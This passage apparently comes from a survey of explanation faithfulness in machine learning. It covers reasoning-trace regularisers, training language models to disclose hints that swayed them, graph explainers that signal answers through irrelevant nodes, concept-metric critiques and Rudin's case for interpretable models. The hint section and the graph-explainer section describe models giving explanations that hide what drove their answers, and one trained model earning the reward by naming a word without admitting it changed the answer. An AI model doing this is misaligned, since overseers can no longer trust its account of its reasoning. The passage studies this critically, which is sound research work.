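Some language models classify a text by comparing it with prototypes (typical examples of each class) and present the closest ones as the explanation. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* that current models of this kind are unfaithful despite their transparent design, and identify two points in the architecture where the explanation can differ from the model's reasoning.

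The researchers report that their two-part remedy, Faithful Alignment, makes the explanations faithful without reducing performance on a range of tasks. They start from a definition of faithfulness and look for places where the architecture violates it, instead of rewarding a high agreement score. This avoids rewarding two models for agreeing for different reasons, but it guarantees faithfulness only if the researchers have found every violation.

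### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Large language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This trace may look like the route to the answer even if the model would have given the same answer without it. In *Causal Consistency Regularization*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) train a model to change its answer when they break the logic of its trace. An earlier version was titled *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*.

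The model first writes a trace and an answer. A small editor network then changes one or more of the trace's operators, such as a plus or minus sign, and a checking program confirms that the original trace was valid and the edited one isn't. The loss is:

total loss = task loss − λ × KL(answer from the original trace ‖ answer from the edited trace)

Because of the minus sign, training rewards a difference between the two predictions, whereas most faithfulness regularisers penalise it. In one example, an edit replaces a step that gave 12 with "20 + 8". An ordinary model still answers 12, but the regularised model answers 28.

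Akter and colleagues measured sensitivity, the share of correctly answered questions for which such an edit changes the answer. The table gives percentages before and after adding the regulariser.

| Task | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.3 → 80.5 | 22.4 → 85.1 |
| Questions needing several documents (HotpotQA) | 78.1 → 77.2 | 25.1 → 84.6 |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 76.8 → 76.1 | 19.8 → 82.3 |
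| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | 70.8 → 70.1 | 28.7 → 67.3 |
| General questions with retrieved passages | 42.1 → 41.7 | 18.3 → 34.9 |

Accuracy fell by less than one point on each of the five tasks. Each drop is about the size of the variation between training runs or smaller, but the fact that all five tasks show one suggests that the regulariser slightly reduces accuracy. It also lengthened training by about 9%.

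The loss rewards something close to higher sensitivity, so two other checks are more informative. A model trained on edits to arithmetic signs had a sensitivity of 71.4% to edits of comparison signs, compared with 12.3% for an ordinary model. The researchers also reworded the medical questions without changing their meaning. The regularised model kept its answer 86.2% of the time and the ordinary model 65.8%, so the training didn't simply make the model react to any change.

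Still, the loss and the sensitivity score both treat any new answer as a success. If the answer changes from 12 to 28, that suggests the model followed the edited step, but a change from 12 to 5 would also count. A model could learn to detect a broken trace and then answer almost at random. The loss also discourages a model from correcting a mistake in its reasoning to reach the right answer, which many users would want it to do.

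KL divergence has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering the loss by making the two predictions more confident and further apart. Akter and colleagues also tried two bounded measures. Sensitivity on the mathematics questions was 83.7% with Jensen–Shannon divergence and 82.4% with total variation distance, so a bounded measure seems to work nearly as well as KL divergence.

#### The limits of the theory

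Akter and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, editing the logic of a trace measures faithfulness better than two older methods that remove words from it. They also prove that a strong enough penalty prevents the model from relying on certain shortcuts. The proofs assume that the edits target steps that cause the answer, and the researchers describe the theory as guiding principles, not formal guarantees in practice.

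They checked this assumption by hand on 200 traces per data set. The targeted operators were genuine causes in 85% of cases for school mathematics but only 71% for medical questions. When an edit changed an irrelevant word in a mathematics trace, the regularised model's sensitivity was 47%, compared with 58% for the better of two word-removal methods.

Akter and colleagues say their approach loses its clear advantage when fewer than 78% of the targeted operators are genuine causes. However, in their noise experiment, their measure was still well ahead of the better word-removal measure at 30% noise (0.65 to 0.51) and fell behind only at 50%. The break-even point is therefore uncertain. It matters most for open-ended questions, where it is hard to say which words determine the logic.

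### Rewarding a model for naming what influenced it

A model's answer can depend on its written explanation even if the explanation omits something important, such as a hint in the question. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this omission with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs.

Some researchers insert a word or a hint into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. For example, a question might say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If that word changes the model's answer about Jordan's motive from helping to taking credit, a faithful explanation should mention it. The model receives a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed its answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

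Half of the insertions in the data changed the original model's answer, so a model that always mentions them, or never does, earns an average reward of only 0.5. The test score is the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the answer and whether the model mentioned it. A model that mentions 80% of the influential insertions and 20% of the others would score 0.6.

The table shows the results before and after training. The new data sets contain types of question that the models didn't see in training.

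| Insertion | Model | Familiar data sets | New data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3 8B | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Hint | Qwen3 8B | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer to new data sets as consistent, but their results support this only for hints. A simple rule that works for hints but not for random words could explain the difference. Each hint names a wrong answer, as in "My teacher believes the answer is C", and the model sees its own answer before it writes the explanation. It could therefore score well by mentioning the hint whenever the two answers match, without any access to what influenced its decision.

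The text and the results table also conflict on how well Llama transferred what it learned from one kind of insertion to the other. The text reports that a model trained on random words scored 0.178 on hints, and treats this as evidence of an abstract rule. In the table, 0.178 is the score of the model trained on hints and tested on random words. The model trained on random words scored 0.057 on hints, barely above the untrained model's 0.038.

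Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's answers. Training changes the model, so some of those insertions may stop having that effect. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions moving towards the old records rather than from better disclosure. They didn't measure task performance after training, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

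An explanation can also mention a word without saying that it influenced the answer. In one example, inserting "tutorially" into an answer option made the model choose a different option. A trained model earned the reward by writing that someone giving directions wouldn't worry about organising them "in a tutorially fashion", even though it didn't say that the word had changed the answer.

#### Learning from examples instead of rewards

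The same researchers also used supervised training to teach models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. When the inserted words were random, the correlation between Qwen3's replies and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 on test questions. But models trained this way still didn't mention the influential words when they explained their answers, and often claimed the words had no effect, so models seem to need separate training to detect an influence and to disclose it.

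Supervised training may work better when the examples are explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a feature attribution method to build one-word explanations that were likely to be faithful, then trained language models on them. This training improved faithfulness on three classification tasks and in three styles of explanation, and the improvement showed signs of transferring to longer explanations and new tasks.

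Training on one style of explanation also improved the others. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had proposed testing for this, because a gain on an untrained type of explanation is harder to explain as the model just learning to satisfy one measure. However, the training examples are only as good as the attribution method that produced them, and these methods often disagree.

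### What carries over to a readable branch

The small drops in accuracy for reasoning traces are weak evidence of how much accuracy a black box would lose if trained to match a small tree or linear model. A trace can contain anything the language model can write, so making the answer depend on it needn't remove useful information. But in the drug example, *f* could agree with *g* only by losing the interaction. The consensus results are more relevant because that penalty also pushes *f* towards a simpler function, and the housing network lost more of its advantage as the penalty's weight rose.

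Some of the tests carry over better than the losses do. Holvoet's independent predictor would suit any system in which one part selects the input that another part receives. For a self-explainable graph network, researchers could give the selected bonds to a separately trained classifier. A large drop in accuracy would suggest a private code between the network's parts, provided the separate classifier had also been trained on similarly small fragments.

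Researchers could apply the scoring method of Cheah and colleagues to the sepsis network and its decision tree. They would change one measurement at a time and record whether the network's answer changed and whether the tree's path for that patient used the measurement. The score would fall if the tree left out influential measurements or used irrelevant ones. If the network were frozen, the records of influence would stay valid, and the test wouldn't affect accuracy. The test would also detect the mismatch in the earlier ward example, even though fidelity there was 100%.

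## Does a higher faithfulness score mean a truer explanation?

Researchers often train a model to reduce the disagreement between *f* and *g*, then report the lower disagreement as evidence of a more faithful explanation. But training lowers the disagreement whether or not *g* better reflects how *f* reaches its predictions. On its own, lower disagreement shows only that the optimiser worked and, if the test data are new, that the agreement carries over to similar inputs.

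The training loss and the faithfulness score can be nearly identical. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses an "unfaithfulness" metric based on the KL divergence between a network's prediction for a whole graph and its prediction from the explanation alone. A network trained with a KL penalty on the same two predictions would do well on this metric almost automatically. *DeepFaith* (2025) uses the metrics in training more explicitly. It scores candidate explanations on ten faithfulness metrics, discards the weaker explanations and trains an explainer to imitate the rest. High scores on those metrics are therefore weak evidence that the explainer is faithful in any other sense.

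### Two features that always occur together

Suppose a lender records whether each applicant missed a payment in the past year (*m*) and whether their account is overdrawn (*o*). Each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and every applicant in the data has both problems or neither. The black box uses only missed payments:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.8*m*

It therefore puts the risk of default at 90% for applicants who missed a payment and 10% for everyone else. The interpretable branch is a linear model that can divide the same weight between the two features:

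*g* = 0.1 + *am* + (0.8 − *a*)*o*

*g* matches *f* exactly on all the training and test data for any value of *a*. At *a* = 0, *g* wrongly attributes the whole difference in risk to overdrafts. The disagreement penalty is already zero and has no gradient, so raising λ changes nothing. The explanation then depends on something unrelated to *f*. For example, adding a penalty on squared weights would give each feature a weight of 0.4, which is also wrong.

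The difference appears when testers change the overdraft entry and leave missed payments alone. If an applicant has both problems and testers change the overdraft to "no", *f* still predicts 90%, but *g* with *a* = 0 drops to 10%. If they reverse the overdraft entry for every applicant, the mean squared disagreement is (0.8 − *a*)². This is 0.64 when *g* uses only overdrafts, 0.16 when it weights the two features equally, and zero only when it uses missed payments alone.

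An applicant might run the same test by accident. She is told that the lender refused her because of her overdraft, so she pays it off, applies again and is refused again.

Real features rarely match perfectly, but a few exceptions hardly affect the faithfulness score. If one applicant in 100 had only one of the two problems, the overdraft model would still agree with *f* on 99% of applicants. The lender could add altered records to the training data, which would push *a* towards 0.8. Training would then also reward agreement on overdraft changes, so a fair test would need to change something else.

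### Graph explanations that only encode the answer

Azzolin and colleagues (2026) show that even self-explainable graph networks, which predict from their explanations, have this problem. In their example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node that aren't connected to anything. The correct label is "yes" if there are more blue nodes than red ones.

The explainer can compare the red and blue nodes itself, then signal "yes" by selecting the violet node or "no" by selecting the green one. The classifier only has to read the colour of the selected node. The network makes no mistakes, but its explanation is a node that appears in every graph and so can't determine the label. Yu and colleagues described a similar failure in 2019 in models that select words from a text.

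Azzolin and colleagues prove that five network designs, including GSAT, CAL and SMGNN, can achieve the lowest possible expected loss this way. The proof assumes that every graph contains a suitable irrelevant node for each class and that the explainer gives clear-cut scores. Penalising the explanation's size doesn't help, because a single node is already the smallest possible explanation.

#### Testing the metrics on known failures

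The researchers then deliberately trained networks to give bad explanations. They added a loss that made the explainer select irrelevant nodes, such as background pixels in images of digits or punctuation in film reviews. This barely affected accuracy. GSAT's fell from 94.7% to 93.8% on the digits and from 80.6% to 79.6% on a set of molecules.

These explanations are known to be unfaithful, so a good metric should reject nearly all of them. Each metric used up to 50 alterations of a graph to test whether the prediction responded as the explanation implied. The table shows the percentage of GSAT's explanations that each metric rejected.

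| Data | Delete everything except the explanation | Delete the explanation | Replace the rest with part of another graph | Delete random edges outside the explanation | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12 | 15 | 3 | 11 | 49 |
| Digits | 65 | 38 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules | 21 | 5 | 99 | 70 | 94 |
| Film reviews | 51 | 19 | 7 | 14 | 62 |

The coloured nodes show why some metrics fail. Deleting edges doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes. Deleting everything except a green node leaves no red or blue nodes, so the answer stays "no" and the explanation passes.

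The researchers' own metric, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), keeps the explanation, removes various parts of the rest of the graph and records the largest change in the prediction. If a graph has five blue nodes and three red ones, removing three blue nodes changes the answer from "yes" to "no" even though the violet node is still there, so the violet node was not enough to produce the "yes".

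EST can reject a faithful explanation, because a partial graph may be unlike anything in the training data. It also can't detect irrelevant material in an explanation that includes everything relevant. When the researchers trained GSAT normally on the film reviews, it selected the whole graph every time, and EST rejected none of these explanations.

Bad explanations also appeared without deliberate manipulation, when the researchers trained networks with their usual losses, tuned to favour small explanations. SMGNN classified 98.9% of the coloured graphs correctly, but EST rejected 87% of its explanations, and the examples in the paper select green and violet nodes. On the film reviews, SMGNN selected emotional words and EST rejected only 4% of its explanations. The usual losses allow this failure but don't always cause it, and you can't tell from a low loss which kind of explanation the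 network has learned.

### When the surrogate does the explaining

To measure how well a set of concepts explains an image classifier's prediction, researchers need a surrogate that turns the concepts back into a prediction. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that some reported gains in faithfulness come from surrogates that are too complex.

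One earlier evaluation trains a neural network with about a million parameters to make this conversion. Another reconstructs the black box's internal representation from the concepts and feeds it to the black box's own final layer. A person reading the explanation can't do either calculation, so a high faithfulness score may be due in large part to the surrogate. Neither evaluation uses the importance scores shown to the user, so those could be wrong without changing the faithfulness score.

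Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), multiplies each concept's activation by its importance and adds up the products for each class. It then compares the probabilities for all classes, using the total variation distance defined earlier.

To test the evaluations, the researchers started with a perfect explanation, the weights of the classifier's own final layer. They then randomised the importance scores, and then both the scores and the concepts. Agreement in the table is the share of images to which the surrogate and black box assign the same class.

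| Evaluation | Perfect explanation | Random importance scores | Random concepts and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network: agreement | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| Reconstruction: agreement | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF: agreement | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF: probability distance | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The trained network gave the random explanation a much better score than the perfect one. The reconstruction method did not react when the importance scores became random. The last two rows show a weakness in using agreement as a measure. With random importance scores, SURF's surrogate still chose the right class 97.5% of the time, but its probabilities were almost as wrong as those from a completely random explanation.

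Kumar and Ahuja found the same pattern in real concept methods. On an object classifier, the ICE method agreed with the black box on 98.9% of images, but its probability distance was 0.628. A sparse autoencoder, which represents images using patterns that are mostly inactive, had the lowest distance, 0.195. HU-MCD agreed with the black box slightly more often than the autoencoder did (99.7% to 99.2%) but had a distance of 0.384, so these methods rank differently on the two measures.

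The researchers conclude that none of the seven methods they tested is faithful. Their standard is demanding, because most of the methods look for each class's concepts only in images of that class. Someone who wants to know why the classifier chose "train" may not need an accurate account of its probabilities for every other object.

#### The case against deletion tests

Kumar and Ahuja also reject deletion tests like those used for FACE. Deleting a concept often means setting its value to zero, but this may leave part of the concept in place or alter other concepts. It can also produce a representation unlike that of any real image, so the network may respond unpredictably.

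Their argument is mostly theoretical, since they left deletion tests out of their experiments. However, one of their results conflicts with a previous deletion test. HU-MCD's developers had used that test to claim that it was more faithful than an earlier method, MCD. With SURF, HU-MCD was better only when both methods used few concepts.

SURF doesn't solve the lender's problem, because it measures agreement on ordinary images. If two concepts always appear together, its score can't show which one the classifier uses. SURF also applies only to a network's final layer.

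### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model converts a frozen image network's activations into scores for named concepts, then trains a new classifier on those scores. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether good accuracy shows that the concepts are meaningful by replacing them with random weighted sums of the activations. Accuracy rose with the number of sums. On CIFAR-100, models with real concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random sums.

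This happens because the classifier can recover the original activations from the random sums. If the activations vary in only 50 independent directions, 50 random sums are normally enough to determine them, just as 50 independent equations determine 50 unknowns. The classifier can then make its usual prediction even though the sums don't represent meaningful concepts.

The researchers also tested real concepts on artificial images of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They compared the learned classifier with a fixed one that applies the correct rule, such as "red, striped and square means class 7". If each concept score measures the concept it is named after, the correct rule should work.

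| How the model learned its concepts | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with learned classifier | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| From images like those in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| From images that look very different | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| From labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| From labels by Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier was perfect every time because it could adapt to concept scores that didn't match their names. With the object detector's labels, the correct rule did little better than the 3% or so expected from guessing among the 36 classes. Random labelling errors did little harm because they tended to cancel out during training, but the detector's errors were systematic.

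Concept accuracy was also a poor guide. It was higher for the detector's labels (85%) than for the different-looking images (77%), even though the correct rule did much worse for the detector's labels. This is probably because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a model that rarely detects a concept is still right most of the time.

Schmalwasser and colleagues use "faithful" to mean that each concept score measures the concept it is named after. In all these models, the prediction depends on the concept scores whether or not they are faithful in this sense. Changing the "red" score, for example, might change the prediction as the classifier's weights imply, even if that score had little to do with redness.

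#### Random concepts for graphs

In *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) check their own model, which classifies linked texts, such as research papers connected by citations, by comparing each text and its neighbours with a list of phrases. They replaced the phrases with random concepts, which were arbitrary numbers such as "99".

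On ordinary test data, the real phrases clearly outperformed the random concepts when the list was short, but the gap narrowed as the list grew. When the researchers gave the test data a different mix of classes from the training data, the random concepts failed at every list length. Han and colleagues recommend a small, carefully chosen set of concepts, and suggest that 30 to 50 are enough for good performance.

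If the gap is narrow, accuracy can't show that the meaning of the phrases matters, though the model may still use it. A wide gap is better evidence, since it shows that the real phrases carry more useful information than arbitrary numbers. Even then, the score for "genetic algorithms" might respond to something else that tends to occur in papers about them.

### Why faithfulness scores disagree

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, found that an explanation can do well on one faithfulness metric and badly on another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show how this happens with three common measures:

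- Infidelity compares the change in the model's output that an explanation predicts with the actual change when testers alter the input. It is the mean squared difference, so lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the drop in the output when only the most important features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop when testers delete the most important features. Higher is better. Many deletion tests extend this idea by deleting features in order of importance.

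In their example, a model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation below assigns an importance to each feature, and the last two measures use the two features that the explanation ranks as most important.

| Importance of the four features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
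| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature, so its infidelity is zero. But its top two features alone produce a score of only 1, a drop of 19, because the model depends on combinations of features. The second is best when only the top two features are kept, since features 2 and 3 produce a score of 7. The third is best when the top two are deleted, since removing features 3 and 4 leaves a score of only 1.

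Agreement can give another ranking. Suppose a linear surrogate predicts the model's score by adding up the four importances. An explanation of 5, 5, 5 and 5 adds up to 20, which is exactly the model's score on this input, while the first explanation adds up to 18. But none of the equal importances matches the effect of removing its feature, and their infidelity is 19.5.

A regulariser that rewards sufficiency would favour the second explanation over the first, because its sufficiency score is better (13 rather than 19), even though its infidelity is worse (25.5 rather than 0). A paper that reported only sufficiency would present this as a gain in faithfulness.

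Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures test different claims, so such conflicts aren't just measurement error. A list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on them, that they are enough to produce it, or that changing them would have a particular effect. The right measure depends on how people will use the explanation.

Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send to people they refuse credit, which gives the "principal reasons" for the decision. These notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications. A regulator investigating discrimination needs to know what the decision depended on, and the applicant with the overdraft needs to know whether paying it off would change the decision.

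### Evidence that the loss did not train for

The most direct reply to the objection is to test *g* on input changes that training did not cover. If the lender trained *g* on altered overdrafts, testers could alter applicants' incomes instead. Success would show that *g* can predict how *f* responds to income changes, but not how *f* responds when several features change together. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, removing feature 3 alone lowers the score by 2 and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. Unrealistic changes can also mislead testers. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work in which a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs hid its dependence on an undesirable feature.

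Random or corrupted explanations provide a baseline. If a random set of concepts scores nearly as well as the real set, the score is poor evidence for the real one. Controls can also separate the effect of a loss from that of other changes. In FACR, for example, the verified graph accounted for most of a gain that might have been credited to the losses. However, a wrong explanation can still beat a random one. The overdraft model would do so easily on the lender's data, despite being wrong about the reason.

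Researchers can also report a metric that they did not use in training, provided that it measures a different property. Insertion tests restore the most important features first. Like sufficiency tests, they give high scores to explanations whose selected features are enough to produce the prediction, so a good score on one after training on the other is weak evidence of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction changes when the selected features are removed, would be a more independent check. But a poor result wouldn't necessarily make the explanation false, because features can be enough to produce a prediction even if the model would reach the same answer without them.

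User tests show whether people can use an explanation. In ExpO's test, for example, participants needed fewer steps to reach a target price. Asking people whether an explanation seems right is much less informative. Azzolin and colleagues trained networks whose explanations closely matched what people expected but left out attributes that the predictions also relied on.

In a stricter test, people would predict *f*'s answer from the explanation, but the test's usefulness would depend on which cases they saw. People using the overdraft model would predict correctly for every applicant in the lender's records but wrongly for someone who had missed a payment without being overdrawn.

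## When is the interpretable model better used alone?

If it takes so much testing to establish that *g* explains *f*, a designer might do better to drop *f* and let *g* make the predictions. Rudin supports this by arguing that *f* would be redundant if *g* matched it on every input, because people could read *g* and get the same predictions, and that *g* is wrong about *f* wherever the two differ.

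If *f* is right about 920 of 1,000 patients and *g* about 880, *f* must be right and *g* wrong for at least 40 patients. These patients are the reason for keeping *f*, but *g* can't explain *f*'s answers for them because its own answers are wrong. A regulariser may reduce this group to 40 without changing either model's accuracy, but to reduce it further, *f* has to get worse or *g* has to get better.

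The dilemma is weaker for local explanations. A separate formula for each patient can match *f* closely without replacing it, because producing the next patient's formula still requires *f*. An explanation can also be true but incomplete, such as "this prediction would change if blood pressure were normal". Rudin objects that incomplete explanations often leave out too much. In one of her examples, heat maps show which parts of a dog photograph influenced a network, and the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

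### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS did. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The shorter model also reduces the chance of clerical error. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

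A readable model also makes it easier to add information that the model lacks. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If they used the three rules instead, they could see at once that seriousness was left out.

She also rejects the usual way of measuring the loss in accuracy, which is to compare models on a fixed data set. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data. Interpreting the results helped the team find and correct problems in the data, which improved performance significantly.

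Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more expertise and computation to build, and that some high-stakes tasks might need a black box. She had not yet encountered such a task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, which is relevant experience but not a systematic survey.

The stronger of her two policy proposals would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

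### What an imperfect explanation can still do

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, yet people rely on them. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw heat maps. In another study, explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

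But they also report cases where explanations made people more likely to accept a computer's answer without checking it, or made the human and the AI perform worse together than they did with no explanation. More importantly for Rudin's argument, the lung study compared a black box with and without explanations, but didn't compare it with a readable model. The study suggests that a hospital already using a black box may benefit from explanations.

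A second reply draws on the philosophy of science. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) compares readable approximations to scientific models, which can help people understand something without being literally true. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, consider such approximations useful for teaching professionals to predict what a system will decide and how it might fail, but distinguish them from explanations in the ordinary sense. Rudin would call them "summaries of predictions", so part of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". A tree that agrees with *f* on 93% of patients may summarise *f* well but is a poor basis for telling one patient why *f* flagged them.

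Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even if *f* is accurate and its explanation is faithful, the two together don't show how the world works. Accuracy compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither tests whether the way the model computes its predictions matches the process that produces the outcomes, such as how a disease causes symptoms. The explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs support from theory or experiments. A readable model used alone has the same limit, since it can also predict well from features that don't cause the outcome.

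### The directly trained baseline

Rudin's weaker proposal is to report the accuracy of a readable model trained directly on the outcomes. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows why this figure matters by comparing a neural network, a linear model trained on the data and a linear surrogate trained to copy the network. The measure is R², the share of the variation a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

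On medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network's predictions closely, with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the directly trained linear model 0.78 and the surrogate 0.67. Anyone who wanted a linear model of insurance costs would therefore have done better to train it directly on the true costs. A paper that reported only the 0.92 and the 0.87 would make the surrogate look accurate.

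Copying can do worse because the surrogate also learns the network's mistakes. In the earlier drug example, *f* started with no mistakes, so copying it and fitting the outcomes would give the same linear model. More generally, if both linear models are exact least-squares fits on the same large sample, the surrogate's extra error equals the part of the network's error that a linear model could have predicted. Here that would be 0.11 of the network's 0.13 error. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe. Some of the gap probably comes from sampling or from how the models were fitted, and Eshbaugh gives no measure of variation for these figures, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

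Fidelity should be compared against the same baseline. Two models that each classify 90% of patients correctly must agree on at least 80% of them, even if neither was trained to match the other. Eshbaugh doesn't report how closely the directly trained linear model matched the network, so it is unclear how much of the 0.92 fidelity came from copying.

In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained house-price models on the middle 80% of the income range, then tested them on both that group and the highest-income 10%. The surrogate's prediction error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle group but 0.086 lower in the high-income group, because the network's error had risen from 0.519 to 0.927. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, so it did not reflect this reversal.

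A distilled model can still beat a directly trained one, because the black box can label extra inputs that have no recorded outcome, and its probabilities may be less noisy than individual yes-or-no outcomes. The only way to find out whether this has happened is to compare the two models.

### How much accuracy is at stake?

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer measure how much of a black box's performance its explanations retain. They read each feature's effect from an explanation, add up the effects and use the total as a prediction. They fit nothing except the average level, so a good score can't come from a powerful surrogate.

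The table shows the average AUC, measured against the true outcomes, with four kinds of black box. The additive model adds up one curve per feature, so a person can read each feature's effect, but it can't represent interactions between features.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Built from partial dependence (average prediction at each value of a feature) | 0.890 |
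| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Built from accumulated local effects (small changes in the prediction, added up) | 0.870 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the SHAP predictor kept about 95% of the black box's advantage over guessing. Selbæk and Hammer say their results lean against Rudin's position but don't settle the debate. The black box was more accurate than the additive model, and its explanations conveyed nearly as much about the task as the additive model did.

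The same numbers can also support Rudin's argument. The black box leads the additive model by 0.017, which means it ranks 17 more pairs correctly in every 1,000. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this lead to interactions, which none of these additive explanations can convey. A doctor using the black box with SHAP would therefore get predictions that score 0.917 but explanations that score 0.895. The additive model's predictions are slightly worse, but its explanations show exactly how it made them.

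A good AUC also doesn't mean that an explanation reproduces the black box. Across the study's 13 real data sets, the SHAP predictor accounted for 80% of the variation in the black box's outputs, and the LIME predictor for 54%.

Selbæk and Hammer state several limits. An explanation can't score higher on their test for conveying interactions, and the test doesn't measure whether people understand the explanation. An explanation spread over forty features could score well and be useless in practice. They excluded a data set on which partial dependence failed badly with one model, and acknowledge that this removed evidence for their theory about when such failures occur. They also accept that fidelity scores don't measure whether people can audit or contest a decision. All their comparisons use fixed data sets, which Rudin considers the wrong test.

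More flexible readable models may narrow the accuracy gap. *XNNTab* (2025) reports a neural network that was about as accurate as XGBoost, a widely used but opaque ensemble of trees, on two of six tabular data sets and slightly less accurate on the other four. The network beat simpler readable models on nearly all six data sets. However, it learns its own features, and a person has to interpret them before the model is readable.

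### Routing easy cases to the readable model

A designer can use different models for different cases. Suppose that in the hospital with 1,000 patients, *f* and *g* each correctly predict 590 of 600 straightforward cases. Among the other 400, *f* correctly predicts 330 and *g* 290. Using *g* for the straightforward cases and *f* for the rest gives 920 correct predictions, as many as *f* alone, and 60% of patients get a decision that people can read.

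*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) calls this percentage the system's transparency. For these patients, *g* makes the decision itself, so it isn't approximating anything. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) therefore gives its fidelity for them as 100%, and suggests using an ordinary explanation tool for the other patients.

Routing some inputs to a simple model can even improve accuracy. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, illustrate this with a grid of 36 squares. A complex model can label each square yes or no, so there are 2³⁶ possible models. If a simple model labels the middle 16 squares in four blocks of four, with one label per block, only 2²⁴ remain, so there are fewer ways to fit noise. Their theory implies that some intermediate level of transparency is best, but they warn that it relies on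 a loose bound and can't be used to find that level. In their experiments, hybrid models performed as well as or better than the black box alone.

It is hard to decide which cases *g* can handle alone. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) points out that using *g* whenever it agrees with *f* requires running *f* on every input, so it saves no computation. This rule also weakens the explanation, since the patient gets *g*'s answer only because *f* gave a similar one. The paper instead uses the input features to choose a model before running either, and limits the share of cases sent to *g* in which quality drops too far. This guarantee assumes that new cases resemble those used to set up the router, and it doesn't identify which patients got a worse prediction.

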